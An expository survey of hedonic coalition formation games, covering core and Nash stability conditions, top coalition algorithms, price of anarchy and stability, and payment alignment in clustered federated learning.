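The top coalition algorithm then finds a core stable partition. It forms the coalition with the highest U, removes its members, and repeats this with the remaining agents until nobody is left. No coalition can block the resulting partition, because the member who was removed earliest would not gain by joining it. When that member was removed, the whole blocking coalition was still available, and the algorithm chose one with at least as high a U. Farrell and Scotchmer (1988), in *Partnerships*, studied partnerships that divide their output equally and showed that a core stable partition always exists and is generically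 unique, meaning there can be several only if outputs happen to produce ties.

Ties also affect efficiency. Suppose four agents stand in a line, each pair of neighbours has U = 1, and every other coalition has U = 0. If the algorithm starts with {2, 3}, agents 1 and 4 get 0. The result is core stable because 2 and 3 cannot do better, but forming {1, 2} and {3, 4} instead would help agents 1 and 4 and harm nobody.

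Caskurlu and Kizilkaya (2022), in *On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property*, prove that these games, in which all members of a coalition get the same utility, always have a partition that is core stable, individually stable and Pareto optimal. One such partition has the lexicographically largest list of agents' utilities, sorted from highest to lowest. A Pareto improvement would produce a larger list, so the partition is Pareto optimal. If a coalition S blocked it, every member of S would gain, and any agent who lost would previously have shared a coalition, and therefore a utility, with a member of S. So among the agents whose utility changed, at least one with the highest previous utility, u, would be in S and would now have more than u. Agents who already had more than u would be unaffected, so the new list would be larger, which is impossible. The same argument rules out a move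 by one agent into a coalition that accepts it.

Finding this partition is NP-hard even if coalitions are limited to three members. If the partition only has to be core stable and individually stable, it is easy to find from a list of the acceptable coalitions. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya do this by running the top coalition algorithm and breaking ties in favour of larger coalitions. Even with a common ranking, a Nash stable partition may not exist. For example, U({1}) = 1, U({1, 2}) = 2 and U({2}) = 3 reproduce the two-agent game in which only one agent wants company.

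### Top coalitions

At each step, the algorithm needs only a coalition that all its members like best, not a full common ranking. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez define a top coalition of a set V of agents as a coalition within V that every member likes at least as much as any other coalition within V. A game has the top coalition property if every non-empty set of agents has a top coalition. The algorithm then yields a core stable partition. If agents are never indifferent, this partition is the only core stable one and is also in the strict core, so it is individually stable and Pareto optimal.

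The opening game has this property if everyone ranks the grand coalition first instead of last. The grand coalition is then the top coalition of all three agents, and each pair is the top coalition of its two members. The agents' preferences over the pairs still form a cycle, so no common ranking fits all three agents, but the grand coalition is stable because nobody wants to leave it.

The weak top coalition property also guarantees a core stable partition. A coalition S within V is a weak top coalition if its members can be put in layers. Members of the first layer like S at least as much as any other coalition within V. Members of each later layer may prefer another coalition within V, but only one that includes somebody from an earlier layer. Suppose three agents have the following preferences, from best to worst:

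- Agent 1: {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1}
- Agent 2: {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3}, {2}
- Agent 3: {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3}, {3}

The set of all three agents has no top coalition, but the grand coalition is a weak top coalition, with agent 1 in the first layer, agent 2 in the second and agent 3 in the third. Agent 2 would like to leave with agent 1, and agent 3 with agent 2, but both are refused, so the grand coalition is core stable. The partition that pairs 1 with 2 and leaves 3 alone is also core stable, because agent 2 would refuse to change it. The weak top coalition property therefore guarantees that a core stable partition exists, but not that it is unique.

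### Single-peaked preferences over a characteristic

Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002) allow agents to disagree about which coalitions are best, provided that they all judge coalitions by one characteristic that can be ordered on a line, such as size. Each agent's preferences must be single-peaked, meaning it has an ideal level and becomes worse off as the coalition moves further from that level in either direction. Bogomolnaia and Jackson prove that an individually stable partition exists under these preferences and also under symmetric additive values.

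When the characteristic is size, a simple procedure often finds such a partition. It orders the agents from the largest ideal size to the smallest and finds the largest k for which the first k agents all have an ideal size of at least k. These k agents form a coalition, and the procedure repeats with the remaining agents. Nobody finds their own coalition too large, so nobody gains by moving to a smaller one. A member whose ideal size is exactly k also refuses any newcomer. If every member would welcome one more agent, the procedure needs further steps.

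In the earlier game with five agents who most prefer to be in a pair, the procedure produces two pairs and leaves one agent alone. That partition is not Nash stable, but it is individually stable because neither pair would accept the agent who is alone.

### Friends and enemies

Alcalde and Revilla proposed top responsiveness for settings such as research teams, where each agent values others for how well they complement it. Given a set X of available agents, agent i's choice set is its favourite coalition within X, which must be unique. Agent i prefers whichever of two coalitions has the choice set it likes better. If two coalitions have the same choice set and one contains the other, agent i prefers the smaller coalition.

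The Top Covering Algorithm draws an arrow from each agent to every member of its choice set among the agents who remain. For each agent, it finds everyone reachable by following arrows. It then forms the smallest of these groups, removes its members and starts again. *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* reports Dimitrov and Sung's proof that the resulting partition is in the strict core.

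The paper itself adds that in games with mutuality, where i is in j's choice set exactly when j is in i's, the algorithm's partition satisfies strict strong Nash stability, meaning that no group of agents can move to new or existing coalitions so that at least one of them gains and none loses. In a three-agent example from the paper, agents 1 and 3 each want only agent 2, and agent 2 wants both. The arrows connect all three, so the grand coalition forms. Agent 1 would rather pair with agent 2, but agent 2 would lose by leaving agent 3.

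Friends-first preferences are a special case of top responsiveness. Each agent divides the others into friends and enemies, prefers coalitions with more friends, and breaks ties in favor of fewer enemies. An additive game with n agents represents these preferences with a value of n for a friend and −1 for an enemy, since one friend then outweighs any number of enemies. If friendship is mutual, the algorithm puts agents linked by a chain of friends into the same coalition.

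Under enemies-first preferences, each agent instead wants as few enemies as possible and uses the number of friends to break ties. An agent has no enemies when alone, so it accepts only coalitions without enemies, and among these it prefers larger ones. Because all agents rank acceptable coalitions by size, the top coalition algorithm applies. The largest group of mutual friends forms first, then the largest such group among the remaining agents, and so on.

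These preferences are bottom responsive, meaning that agents judge a coalition by the worst groups it contains. *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* proves that every bottom responsive game has a strongly individually stable partition. In such a partition, no group can move so that all the movers gain and nobody in the coalitions they join loses. The partition is therefore core stable and individually stable.

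### Limits on which coalitions can form

Some coalitions may be impossible for legal or practical reasons. Pápai (2004), in *Unique stability in simple coalition formation games*, shows that there is exactly one core stable partition, whatever the agents' preferences, if and only if the collection of permissible coalitions is single-lapping. In such a collection, two coalitions never share more than one member and coalitions do not form cycles.

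Suppose the permissible coalitions are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, along with all singletons. A search for a top coalition can start at any coalition and move to another whenever a member of the current one likes that other coalition best. Because the coalitions form no cycle, the search cannot return to a coalition it has left, so it must end at one that all its members like best. That coalition forms, and the search starts again among the remaining agents.

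The three pairs in the opening game violate single-lapping because they form a cycle. The four possible couples in a marriage market with two men and two women also form a cycle. Gale and Shapley showed that such a market always has a stable matching, but it may have two. Single-lapping is therefore necessary to guarantee that a stable partition is unique, but not to guarantee that one exists.

Looser restrictions can still guarantee individual stability. In *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication*, by Igarashi and Elkind, agents are the nodes of a graph, and a group can form only if its members form a connected subgraph. If the graph has no cycles, an efficient algorithm finds an individually stable partition for any preferences. Single-lapping usually fails here, since {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, which share two members, may both be permissible.

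Restrictions can also apply to each agent's preferences separately, as top responsiveness does. Pápai (2013) points out in *Individual Preference Restrictions in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* that such restrictions still guarantee stability when agents leave or arrive, provided that the newcomers' preferences also satisfy them. The common ranking and top coalition properties do not guarantee this, because they restrict how agents' preferences relate to one another.

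For games with at least four agents and no indifference, Pápai identifies the one individual restriction that guarantees a non-empty core on sufficiently rich sets of preferences. If an agent prefers each of two coalitions to being alone, the agent must like their intersection at least as much as one of them. This restriction helps when a coalition T blocks a partition and partly overlaps one of its coalitions, S. The agents in both prefer T to S, so by the restriction they also prefer the intersection to S and could have left S together, without the rest of T. Such a T therefore cannot block a partition made of suitable coalitions that no subgroup wants to leave.

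This restriction is severe because any two coalitions that an agent finds acceptable must have another member in common. For example, agent 1 cannot find both {1, 2} and {1, 3} acceptable, because their intersection is agent 1 alone, which would be worse than either. No agent can therefore regard two people as alternative partners.

### Alignment and the division of output

The common ranking property requires everyone in a coalition to receive the same utility, but many firms don't divide their output equally. In *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, Pycia (2010; final version 2012) asks which other ways of dividing output guarantee a non-empty core. Preferences are pairwise aligned if any two agents rank the coalitions that contain them both, other than the grand coalition, in the same way.

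Pairwise alignment does not guarantee a core stable partition in every individual game. The opening game is a counterexample. It satisfies pairwise alignment trivially, because any two of the three agents share only one coalition besides the grand coalition. Pycia therefore considers a range of circumstances, each with its own preferences. The range must be rich, which means roughly that an agent can rank a coalition anywhere relative to others, depending on the circumstances. If there are at least four agents and they can form any coalition, a core stable partition exists in all circumstances exactly when preferences are pairwise aligned in all circumstances. The result also covers firms hiring workers, if there are at least two firms and each can employ at least two workers but not all of them.

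A fourth agent shows how richness rules out the cycle from the opening game. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 again disagree about the pairs, and let D be the coalition {1, 2, 3}. By richness, there are circumstances in which agent 1 ranks D between {1, 2} and {1, 3} while the ranking of the pairs stays the same. Alignment then has the following consequences:

- Agent 1 prefers {1, 2} to D, so agent 2 does too. Agent 2 likes {2, 3} even better.
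- Agent 2 prefers {2, 3} to D, so agent 3 does too. Agent 3 likes {1, 3} even better.
- Agent 3 prefers {1, 3} to D, so agent 1 must do too.

But agent 1 ranks D above {1, 3}, so the cycle is impossible. Pycia extends this to cycles of any length. Without cycles, all coalitions except the grand coalition fit into one ranking that is consistent with everyone's preferences, so the top coalition algorithm can be applied to them. If everyone prefers the grand coalition to the partition the algorithm produces, the grand coalition is core stable.

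Equal sharing produces aligned preferences, and so does Nash bargaining, which divides output to maximise the product of the members' utilities. An example from Pycia has two firms, f and g, and two workers, 1 and 2. An agent's utility from a share s of output is 5s^(1/2) for f, s for g, 16s^(1/6) for worker 1 and 4s^(1/2) for worker 2. Firm g produces an output of 1, either alone or with one worker, and the other three agents produce nothing alone. The table shows the remaining coalitions and their members' shares under three rules, with shares in the same order as the members.

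| Coalition | Output | Equal sharing | Nash bargaining | In proportion to utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {f, 1} | 27 | 13.5, 13.5 | 20.3, 6.8 | 13.1, 13.9 |
| {f, 2} | 25 | 12.5, 12.5 | 12.5, 12.5 | 13.9, 11.1 |
| {f, 1, 2} | 27 | 9, 9, 9 | 11.6, 3.9, 11.6 | 9.4, 10.0, 7.5 |
| {g, 1, 2} | 43 | 14.3, 14.3, 14.3 | 25.8, 4.3, 12.9 | 18.6, 13.0, 11.4 |

(For {g, 1, 2} under Nash bargaining, Pycia prints shares of 18.4, 6.1 and 18.4, which would follow if g's utility were the square root of s. The stable partition is the same either way.)

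Under Nash bargaining, the ratio of utility to marginal utility is the same for all members of a coalition, and each member's share rises with that ratio, so all agents rank coalitions by this ratio. In this example, shares are proportional to the exponents in the utility functions, so the ratio is output divided by the sum of the members' exponents. It is 40.5 for {f, 1}, 25.8 for {g, 1, 2}, 25 for {f, 2} and 23.1 for {f, 1, 2}. The algorithm forms {f, 1} first, and g and worker 2 then stay alone.

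In the last column, each member's share is proportional to the utility it would get from the coalition's whole output. The core is empty under this rule because worker 1 would leave {g, 1, 2} to join firm f, f would leave worker 1 for worker 2, and worker 2 would leave f to join g and worker 1. Pycia calls this rule Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining, although the solution of that name normally gives all members the same fraction of the utility they would get from the whole output. Pycia's thesis, *Essays on Economic Design and Coalition Formation*, also lists the Shapley bargaining solution among the rules under which the core can be empty, and Tullock's rent-seeking game among those that guarantee a non-empty core.

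In *Rationing rules and stable coalition structures*, Gallo and Inarra use two properties to identify which continuous rationing rules guarantee a core stable partition when coalitions produce too little to meet their members' claims. Resource monotonicity means that no member loses when there is more to divide. Consistency means that if some members take their shares and leave, applying the rule again to what remains gives the others the same shares as before.

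Pycia shows that the core stable partition is unique if agents are never indifferent and alignment also holds for the grand coalition. *The existence of a unique core partition in coalition formation games* (Inal, 2019) gives a more general condition for uniqueness that strengthens the results of Pycia and of Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez.

### A necessary and sufficient condition

*The core-partition of hedonic games* (Iehlé, 2007) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a game to have a non-empty core, called pivotal balancedness. The condition depends on a choice of one or more pivotal members in every coalition. A family of coalitions is balanced with respect to this choice if its coalitions can be given non-negative weights so that, for each agent, the weights of the coalitions in which it is pivotal sum to 1. The game is pivotally balanced if, for some choice of pivotal members,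 every balanced family admits a partition of the agents in which each agent is at least as well off as in at least one of the family's coalitions that contain it.

Every game with a core stable partition π satisfies this condition. The pivotal members of each coalition S can be those who do not strictly prefer S to their own coalition in π. Each S has at least one such member because S does not block π. In a balanced family, every agent is pivotal in some coalition, and the agent likes π at least as much as that coalition. The same partition π therefore matches every balanced family.

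This argument also shows why the condition is hard to use. The pivotal members are the agents who would refuse to join a blocking coalition, and they are easy to identify only if a core stable partition is already known. Otherwise, one may have to try many choices of pivotal members and check all the balanced families of coalitions for each, and a game with just ten agents has 1,023 coalitions. The sufficient conditions cover fewer games, but most of these conditions come with a procedure for building the partition.

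### How much welfare a core stable partition can lose

Caskurlu and Kizilkaya prove that, under a common ranking with non-negative utilities, the core's price of anarchy and price of stability are both n. For the upper bound, let π be core stable and π* be a partition with the highest welfare. Suppose some agent's utility in π* exceeded SW(π), the total welfare of π. All members of its coalition in π* would have that same utility, which is more than any agent gets in π, so the coalition would block π. Hence no agent's utility in π* exceeds SW(π), and the welfare of π* is at most n · SW(π).

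A small change to the proof gives a better bound when coalitions are small. Each coalition S in π* has a member who gets at least U(S) in π, because otherwise S would block. So the welfare of S, |S| · U(S), is at most |S| times that member's utility in π. Summing over all coalitions in π* shows that the welfare of π* is at most k · SW(π), where k is the size of the largest coalition in π*. The welfare loss can therefore be large only if the optimum contains a large coalition.

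The price of stability can come close to n, the number of agents. Suppose agent 1 gets 1 when alone, everyone gets 0.99 in the grand coalition, and all other coalitions give their members 0. Agent 1 must then be alone in every core stable partition, so everyone else gets 0. With n = 10, stable welfare is 1, while the grand coalition has welfare 9.9. Raising 0.99 toward 1 brings the ratio arbitrarily close to 10.

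The partition in which agent 1 is alone is also Pareto optimal, because agent 1 would be worse off in any other coalition. The other nine agents each forgo 0.99 so that agent 1 can gain 0.01. This loss occurs because a coalition's utility comes in fixed shares. If agents could make payments, the nine could each pay 0.002 to keep agent 1 with them, and all ten would be better off than in the stable partition.

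Equal sharing has the same effect in business partnerships. Farrell and Scotchmer show that equal sharing inefficiently limits the size of partnerships when people differ in ability. Suppose four people have abilities 10, 9, 5 and 4, and a partnership's output is the sum of its members' abilities, plus 20% of that sum for each member after the first.

| Partnership | Output | Share per partner |
|---|---|---|
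| {10} | 10 | 10 |
| {10, 9} | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| {10, 9, 5} | 33.6 | 11.2 |
| {10, 9, 5, 4} | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| {5, 4} | 10.8 | 5.4 |

The two most able people form a partnership, leaving the other two to form their own. The two pairs produce a total of 33.6, but all four would produce 44.8 in a single partnership. The abler two would lose only 0.2 each in the larger partnership, while the other two would gain 5.8 each. Farrell and Scotchmer also examine when this inefficiency disappears as identical copies of the members are added to the population.

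Unequal sharing can lead to lower output than equal sharing. In Pycia's example, equal sharing leads to {g, 1, 2}, which produces 43, the highest possible output. Nash bargaining leads to a total output of only 28, with 27 from {f, 1} and 1 from g. Worker 1 prefers to work with f because it gets 6.8 there and only 4.3 in {g, 1, 2}. Firm g and worker 2 would gain 24.8 and 12.9 if worker 1 joined them, far more than the extra 2.5 worker 1 would need, but they cannot commit to giving it a larger share. Pycia describes this as an element of hold-up, in which some beneficial coalitions don't form because agents with strong bargaining power cannot promise a weak partner enough.

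The bound of n also depends on members of a coalition having equal utilities, not just on their agreeing about which coalitions are better. Suppose agent 1 gets 1 alone and 0.99 with agent 2, while agent 2 gets 0 alone and M > 0 with agent 1. The ranking {1}, {1, 2}, {2} is consistent with both agents' preferences, and the only core stable partition keeps them apart. Its welfare is 1, compared with M + 0.99 if they are together. M can be arbitrarily large, so agreement on the ranking guarantees here that a core stable partition exists and is Pareto optimal, but it does not limit the welfare loss.

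Restrictions that also limit the size of utilities can give better welfare guarantees. One example is friends-first preferences with mutual friendship, where each agent values a friend at n and an enemy at −1. If a coalition formed by the Top Covering Algorithm has a members and E pairs of friends, these friendships contribute at most 2nE to the optimal welfare. The coalition's own welfare is 2nE minus 2 for each pair of enemies, or 2nE − a(a − 1) + 2E. Because the friendships connect all its members, E is at least a − 1, so a(a − 1) is at most nE. The coalition's welfare is therefore at least (n + 2)E, which is more than half of 2nE.

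The strict core partition found by the algorithm thus has more than half of the highest possible welfare if there is at least one friendship. It can still fall short of the optimum. For example, if ten agents are in a line and each is friends only with its neighbours, the algorithm returns the grand coalition, which has welfare 108. Splitting the line in half would raise welfare to 136, but the two agents at the break would then leave their halves to form a pair.

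## When is the partition with the highest total utility also stable?

Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved in 2002 that every partition with the highest social welfare in a symmetric additively separable game is Nash stable. The best Nash stable partition in such a game therefore has the highest possible welfare, so the price of stability is 1. Each step of the proof depends on an assumption that many games violate.

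### Welfare as a potential function

Suppose agent i leaves coalition S to join coalition T, which may be empty. Let v(i, T) be the sum of i's values for the members of T, and v(i, S) the sum of its values for the other members of S. The move changes i's utility by d = v(i, T) − v(i, S). By symmetry, each agent values i as much as i values that agent, so the members of T gain v(i, T) in total and the agents left in S lose v(i, S) in total. The combined utility of everyone else therefore also changes by d, and social welfare changes by 2d.

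In the earlier three-agent game, a and b value each other at 3, and c and each of them value each other at 2. If c joins the pair {a, b}, c gains 4 and a and b gain 2 each, so welfare rises from 6 to 14.

Every move that benefits the agent making it therefore raises welfare, so no agent can gain by moving from a partition with the highest welfare. Each game has finitely many partitions, so a partition with the highest welfare always exists, and it is Nash stable. It also satisfies the three weaker single-agent notions of stability, so the price of stability is 1 for these notions as well as for Nash stability.

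Hanaka, Kiya and colleagues (2019), in *Computational Complexity of Hedonic Games on Sparse Graphs*, note that social welfare is exactly twice the sum of the values inside coalitions. That sum is a potential function, a number assigned to each partition that rises whenever an agent gains by moving. Here it rises by exactly the agent's gain. Agents who keep making such moves must therefore eventually stop, though possibly only after exponentially many moves. Gairing and Savani (2015), in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, apply the same argument to several rules that let coalition members veto or vote on moves. The argument still works because these rules only remove moves, and the remaining ones still raise the potential.

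The argument also works when only some partitions are permissible, provided that every move leads to another permissible partition. Bullinger and colleagues show that symmetric games with bounds on coalition size have a Nash stable partition if agents may not leave a coalition that would become too small. Without that rule, even a contractually individually stable partition may not exist. Suppose four agents must form coalitions of two or three, so they must form two pairs. Agents 1, 2 and 3 value each other at 1, and agent 4 has value 0 with everyone. Whoever is paired with agent 4 gains by joining the other pair, whose members also gain, and agent 4 loses nothing. The move raises welfare from 2 to 6, but it leaves agent 4 alone, in a coalition that is too small.

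If every coalition has a fixed size, agents can only trade places. When i and j swap coalitions, total utility changes by twice the change in their combined utility, because they are in different coalitions both before and after the swap, so their value for each other never counts. *Hedonic Games with Fixed-Size Coalitions* (2022) defines a partition as swap stable if no swap makes one of the two agents better off without harming the other. Such a swap would raise total utility, so the partition with the highest total utility among those with the prescribed sizes is always swap stable.

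### What happens without symmetry

The proof uses symmetry to equate what i gets from its companions with what they get from i. Without symmetry, i's move can reduce the others' total utility by more than i gains. In the two-agent game with values 1 and −2, agent 1 gains 1 by joining agent 2, who loses 2, so welfare falls. Bullinger notes in *Boundaries to Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that most classes of hedonic games contain "run-and-chase" situations like this one.

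Even when a Nash stable partition exists, it may be far from optimal. Suppose agent a values b at 1 and c at 2, while b values a at 10 and c values a at 1. Agents b and c value each other at −11. The best partition pairs a with b, for a welfare of 11. But a gains 1 by moving to c, while b loses 10 and c gains 1, so welfare falls to 3. The resulting partition {a, c}, {b} is Nash stable because b would have utility 10 − 11 = −1 if it joined them, and no other partition is Nash stable. If we replace 10 by a larger number M and −11 by −(M + 1), the optimum rises to M + 1 while stable welfare stays at 3. The price of stability is therefore unbounded when utilities need not be symmetric.

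Averaging the two values in each pair makes the game symmetric without changing welfare. Agents a and b then value each other at 5.5, a and c value each other at 1.5, and a stays with b. If utilities are in money, b can keep a by paying it 4.5 for as long as they are together. Payments that split the joint value of every pair equally would make the optimum Nash stable in any additively separable game.

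The proof also depends on each value belonging to a pair of players. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* extends the potential argument to games in which a set D of any size can have a weight w(D), which each member receives whenever all of D is in the same coalition. The sum of the weights inside coalitions still changes by exactly the mover's gain, so a Nash stable partition exists. But welfare counts w(D) once for each member of D, so it is no longer a fixed multiple of the potential, and the partition with the highest welfare may be unstable.

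For example, suppose a game has three agents, with a weight of 5 on the set of all three, −3 on each of {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and 0 on every other set. The grand coalition gives agents 1 and 2 utility 2 each and agent 3 utility −1. Its welfare of 3 is the highest possible, but agent 3 would rather be alone, and leaving raises its utility by 1 while lowering welfare by 3. Every Nash stable partition of this game has welfare 0.

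### Bad Nash stable partitions

In a symmetric additive game, a partition is Nash stable exactly when no move by a single agent raises welfare. Such a partition is a local maximum of welfare, which can be much lower than the global maximum.

Suppose four agents have the symmetric values v(a, b) = v(c, d) = 0, v(a, c) = v(b, d) = 1 and v(a, d) = v(b, c) = −1. In the partition {a, b}, {c, d}, every agent has utility 0. An agent who moved to the other pair would join one agent it values at 1 and one it values at −1, so its utility would still be 0. An agent who left to be alone would also have utility 0. The partition is therefore Nash stable with welfare 0, while {a, c}, {b, d} has welfare 4.

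The price of anarchy is infinite here because stable welfare is 0, but it is also unbounded when stable welfare is positive. If a and b value each other at 0.01, and so do c and d, then each agent has utility 0.01 in {a, b}, {c, d} and would lose by moving. Stable welfare is 0.04 and the optimum is still 4, a ratio of 100. Replacing 0.01 with smaller positive numbers makes the ratio as large as we like.

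Agents a and c would both gain by leaving to form a pair, so {a, c} blocks the bad partition. Neither can form this pair by moving alone, because a can join c only by joining d as well. In the original game, a could leave b without losing utility and wait for c to follow, but Nash stability requires only that no agent can gain immediately by moving alone.

Agents can also be stuck in a coalition that is too large. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (Hasan, 2026) describes a game with two pairs of friends who dislike the other pair. If friends value each other at 10 and all other values are −4, each agent has utility 10 − 8 = 2 in the grand coalition, and an agent who leaves ends up alone with 0. The grand coalition is therefore Nash stable with welfare 8, although separating the two pairs would raise welfare to 40.

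The welfare loss can be unbounded only if some values are negative. Suppose all values are symmetric and non-negative, and a Nash stable partition has k coalitions. No agent would gain by moving to another coalition, so its values for all other agents sum to at most k times its utility. The grand coalition is optimal and gives each agent that sum, so its welfare is at most k times the stable welfare. An agent who is alone in the stable partition must have value 0 with everyone, since it would otherwise join someone. We can therefore ignore such agents. The remaining coalitions have at least two members each, so there are at most n/2 of them, and the price of anarchy is at most n/2.

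Six agents in three pairs reach this bound if partners value each other at 2 and all other values are 1. Joining another pair would give an agent 1 + 1 = 2, the same as its current utility, so the partition is Nash stable. Its welfare is 12, while the grand coalition gives each agent utility 6, for a welfare of 36.

*Hedonic Games with Fixed-Size Coalitions* studies games in which agents can only swap places among k coalitions of fixed sizes. When values are 0 or 1, it finds that the price of anarchy for swap stable partitions is exactly 2k − 1.

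### Groups can block the optimum

In the four-agent game, the core excludes the bad partition because {a, c} would leave it. The optimum withstands some group moves. If several agents leave the same coalition and stay together, the values among them don't change, so welfare changes by twice the group's combined gain, just as it does for a single mover. So no group within one coalition of an optimal partition can gain by breaking away. In *Coalitional Affinity Games and the Stability Gap*, Brânzei and Larson call this property inner stability and prove that the optimum of every symmetric game has it. A coalition that blocks the optimum must draw members from at least two coalitions in the partition.

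Brânzei and Larson give a four-agent example of such a coalition, shown here for one choice of its parameter. Agents x and y value each other at 10, x and t value each other at 9, and so do y and z. Agents z and t value each other at 1, and the other two pairs dislike each other strongly. The best partition is {x, t}, {y, z}, with welfare 36. It is not in the core, because x and y would each gain 1 by pairing up, although z and t would then lose 9 each. It is Nash stable, because each agent would lose by moving alone. The partition {x, y}, {z, t} is core stable and has welfare 22.

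The core can also be empty. Aziz and colleagues give a symmetric game with six agents, adapted from an example by Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez. The values are 6 for the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, 5 for {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {1, 6}, and 4 for {1, 3}, {3, 5} and {1, 5}. Every other pair has value −33, which is low enough that no individually rational partition puts the two agents together. Three partitions reach the highest possible welfare of 42.

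| Optimal partition | Utilities of agents 1 to 6 | Blocking coalition | Its members' new utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}, {6} | 6, 6, 10, 11, 9, 0 | {1, 5, 6} | 9, 10, 11 |
| {1, 5, 6}, {3, 4}, {2} | 9, 0, 6, 6, 10, 11 | {1, 2, 3} | 10, 11, 9 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {5, 6}, {4} | 10, 11, 9, 0, 6, 6 | {3, 4, 5} | 10, 11, 9 |

If the blocking coalition in one row forms and the agents left behind stay as they are, the partition becomes the one in the next row, and the last row leads back to the first. All three partitions are Nash stable, yet groups could move between them forever. Welfare stays at 42 throughout, so it is not a potential function for these moves. When agents 1, 5 and 6 form their coalition, they gain a total of 15 (3, 1 and 11), and agents 2, 3 and 4 lose the same total (6, 4 and 5).

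### Partitions that are only nearly optimal

Computing an optimal partition is NP-hard even in symmetric games, so in practice one may have to settle for an approximation. Pagano and Schlenga point out that no stability guarantee is known for partitions that approximately maximise utilitarian welfare. A small example rules out any general guarantee for the four single-agent notions. Suppose agents 1 and 2 value each other at 99, agents 3 and 4 value each other at 1, and all other values are 0. The partition {1, 2}, {3}, {4} has 99% of the highest possible welfare. But agent 3 would gain by joining agent 4, who would also gain, so the partition is not even contractually individually stable. Replacing 99 with a larger number brings welfare as close to the optimum as we like without making the partition stable. (Nash welfare, the geometric mean of utilities, behaves differently: Pagano and Schlenga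 prove that in symmetric games any approximation of a positive optimum is contractually Nash stable.)

If agents start from an approximately optimal partition and move whenever they can gain, until no one can, welfare only rises, so they reach a Nash stable partition that is at least as good. Hasan uses this procedure to combine approximation algorithms with Nash stability.

### When payments do not follow the surplus

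Equal payments within pairs can make an optimal partition stable, but only if the payments reflect what coalitions produce. Hasan's 2026 paper examines this condition in federated learning, where participants train a machine-learning model together without pooling their data. In the clustered version, they divide into coalitions that each train their own model. A coalition S produces a surplus W(S), the benefit of its model minus all costs. A coordinator pays the participants and keeps what is left.

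Hasan considers payments that give i and j the same net amount v(i, j) whenever they are in the same coalition. An agent's utility is the sum of these amounts, and it is 0 when the agent is alone. The payments are budget feasible if the members' utilities in every possible coalition S add up to at most W(S). Social welfare here is the total surplus of all coalitions, including the coordinator's share, so for any partition π

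SW(π) = 2P(π) + R(π),

where P(π) is the sum of v(i, j) over all pairs inside coalitions and R(π) is the surplus the coordinator keeps. The participants play a symmetric additive game with potential P, so a Nash stable partition exists. But a gainful move that raises P may lower R by more than it raises 2P.

Budget feasibility alone does not limit this loss. In Hasan's two-agent construction, each agent produces a surplus of 1/2 alone, and together they produce ρ > 1. The payment rule sets v(1, 2) = −1, so each agent would have utility −1 if they were together. Both therefore prefer to be alone, and the only Nash stable partition has welfare 1. The optimum is ρ, which can be arbitrarily large. The rule is budget feasible because the budget only limits payments from above. The construction does not rule out good payments, since with ρ = 100 a sensible coordinator could give each agent 1 and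 still keep 98.

Hasan's alignment condition limits how much surplus the coordinator keeps in an optimal partition π*. Let π be a partition that maximises P, which is therefore Nash stable. Since P(π*) is at most P(π) and R(π) is not negative,

SW(π*) = 2P(π*) + R(π*) ≤ 2P(π) + R(π*) ≤ SW(π) + R(π*).

The best Nash stable partition thus falls short of the optimum by at most R(π*). If the coordinator keeps at most a fraction δ < 1 of the optimal welfare, the price of stability is at most 1/(1 − δ). If the coordinator keeps nothing in any coalition, the price of stability is 1, as in Bogomolnaia and Jackson's theorem. Keeping nothing requires each coalition's surplus to equal the sum of its pairs' values, so an agent alone must produce no surplus. For some surplus functions, no payments allow this.

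A three-agent example shows how the loss arises. Agents 1 and 2 produce 0.5 together and nothing alone, while agent 3 produces 0.5 alone. The best partition leaves agent 3 alone and has welfare 1, but the coordinator keeps all of agent 3's surplus. The payments are v(1, 2) = 0.25 and v(1, 3) = v(2, 3) = 0.05, so agent 3 gains 0.1 by joining the others. The grand coalition is the only Nash stable partition and produces only 0.7. Here δ = 0.5, so the bound allows a price of 2, while the actual price is about 1.43. Hasan shows that the price approaches the bound as agent 3's payments shrink toward 0 and the surplus of every coalition that includes agent 3 and at least one other agent falls accordingly.

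Hasan also tested the payments on five groups of four participants training image classifiers. Four participants can form only 15 partitions, so Hasan could check the welfare and stability of each. In the main setting, each group had only one Nash stable partition, and it was optimal. This is a limited test of cooperation, because the optimum left everyone alone in three groups and paired only two participants in the other two. When Hasan made the models less valuable relative to their costs, two groups no longer met the requirement that each participant produce a non-negative surplus alone. The other three had prices of stability of 1.29, 1.23 and 1.04. In those three groups, δ was above 1, so the alignment condition gave no guarantee.

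Dividing each coalition's surplus equally leaves nothing for the coordinator. It guarantees a core stable partition but not a Nash stable one, and three of the five groups had no Nash stable partition in the main setting. Larger payments did not always help. In one group, raising the limits on positive pair payments reduced the coordinator's share of the optimal welfare from 92% to 52%, which tightened the theoretical bound. But the participants' stable partition was no longer optimal, and the price of stability rose from 1 to 1.18.

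## How much welfare do single-agent moves cost when agents value the average of their group?

In a symmetric additively separable game, a move that benefits the mover by d raises social welfare by 2d. This no longer holds when agents average their values, because every arrival or departure changes the number by which the other members divide, so a newcomer whom nobody dislikes can still make a coalition worse off.

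Suppose utilities are fractional, values are symmetric, and agent i joins coalition T. Let v(i, T) be the sum of i's values for the members of T, and SW(T) their total utility before i arrives. Agent i then gets v(i, T)/(|T| + 1), and the other members together gain

(v(i, T) − SW(T)) / (|T| + 1).

An agent i who was alone gains by joining a coalition T whenever v(i, T) is positive, but the existing members of T gain in total only if v(i, T) exceeds their combined welfare before i joins. If i leaves a coalition S, the remaining agents gain a total of (SW(S∖i) − v(i, S)) / |S|, where SW(S∖i) is their welfare after i leaves.

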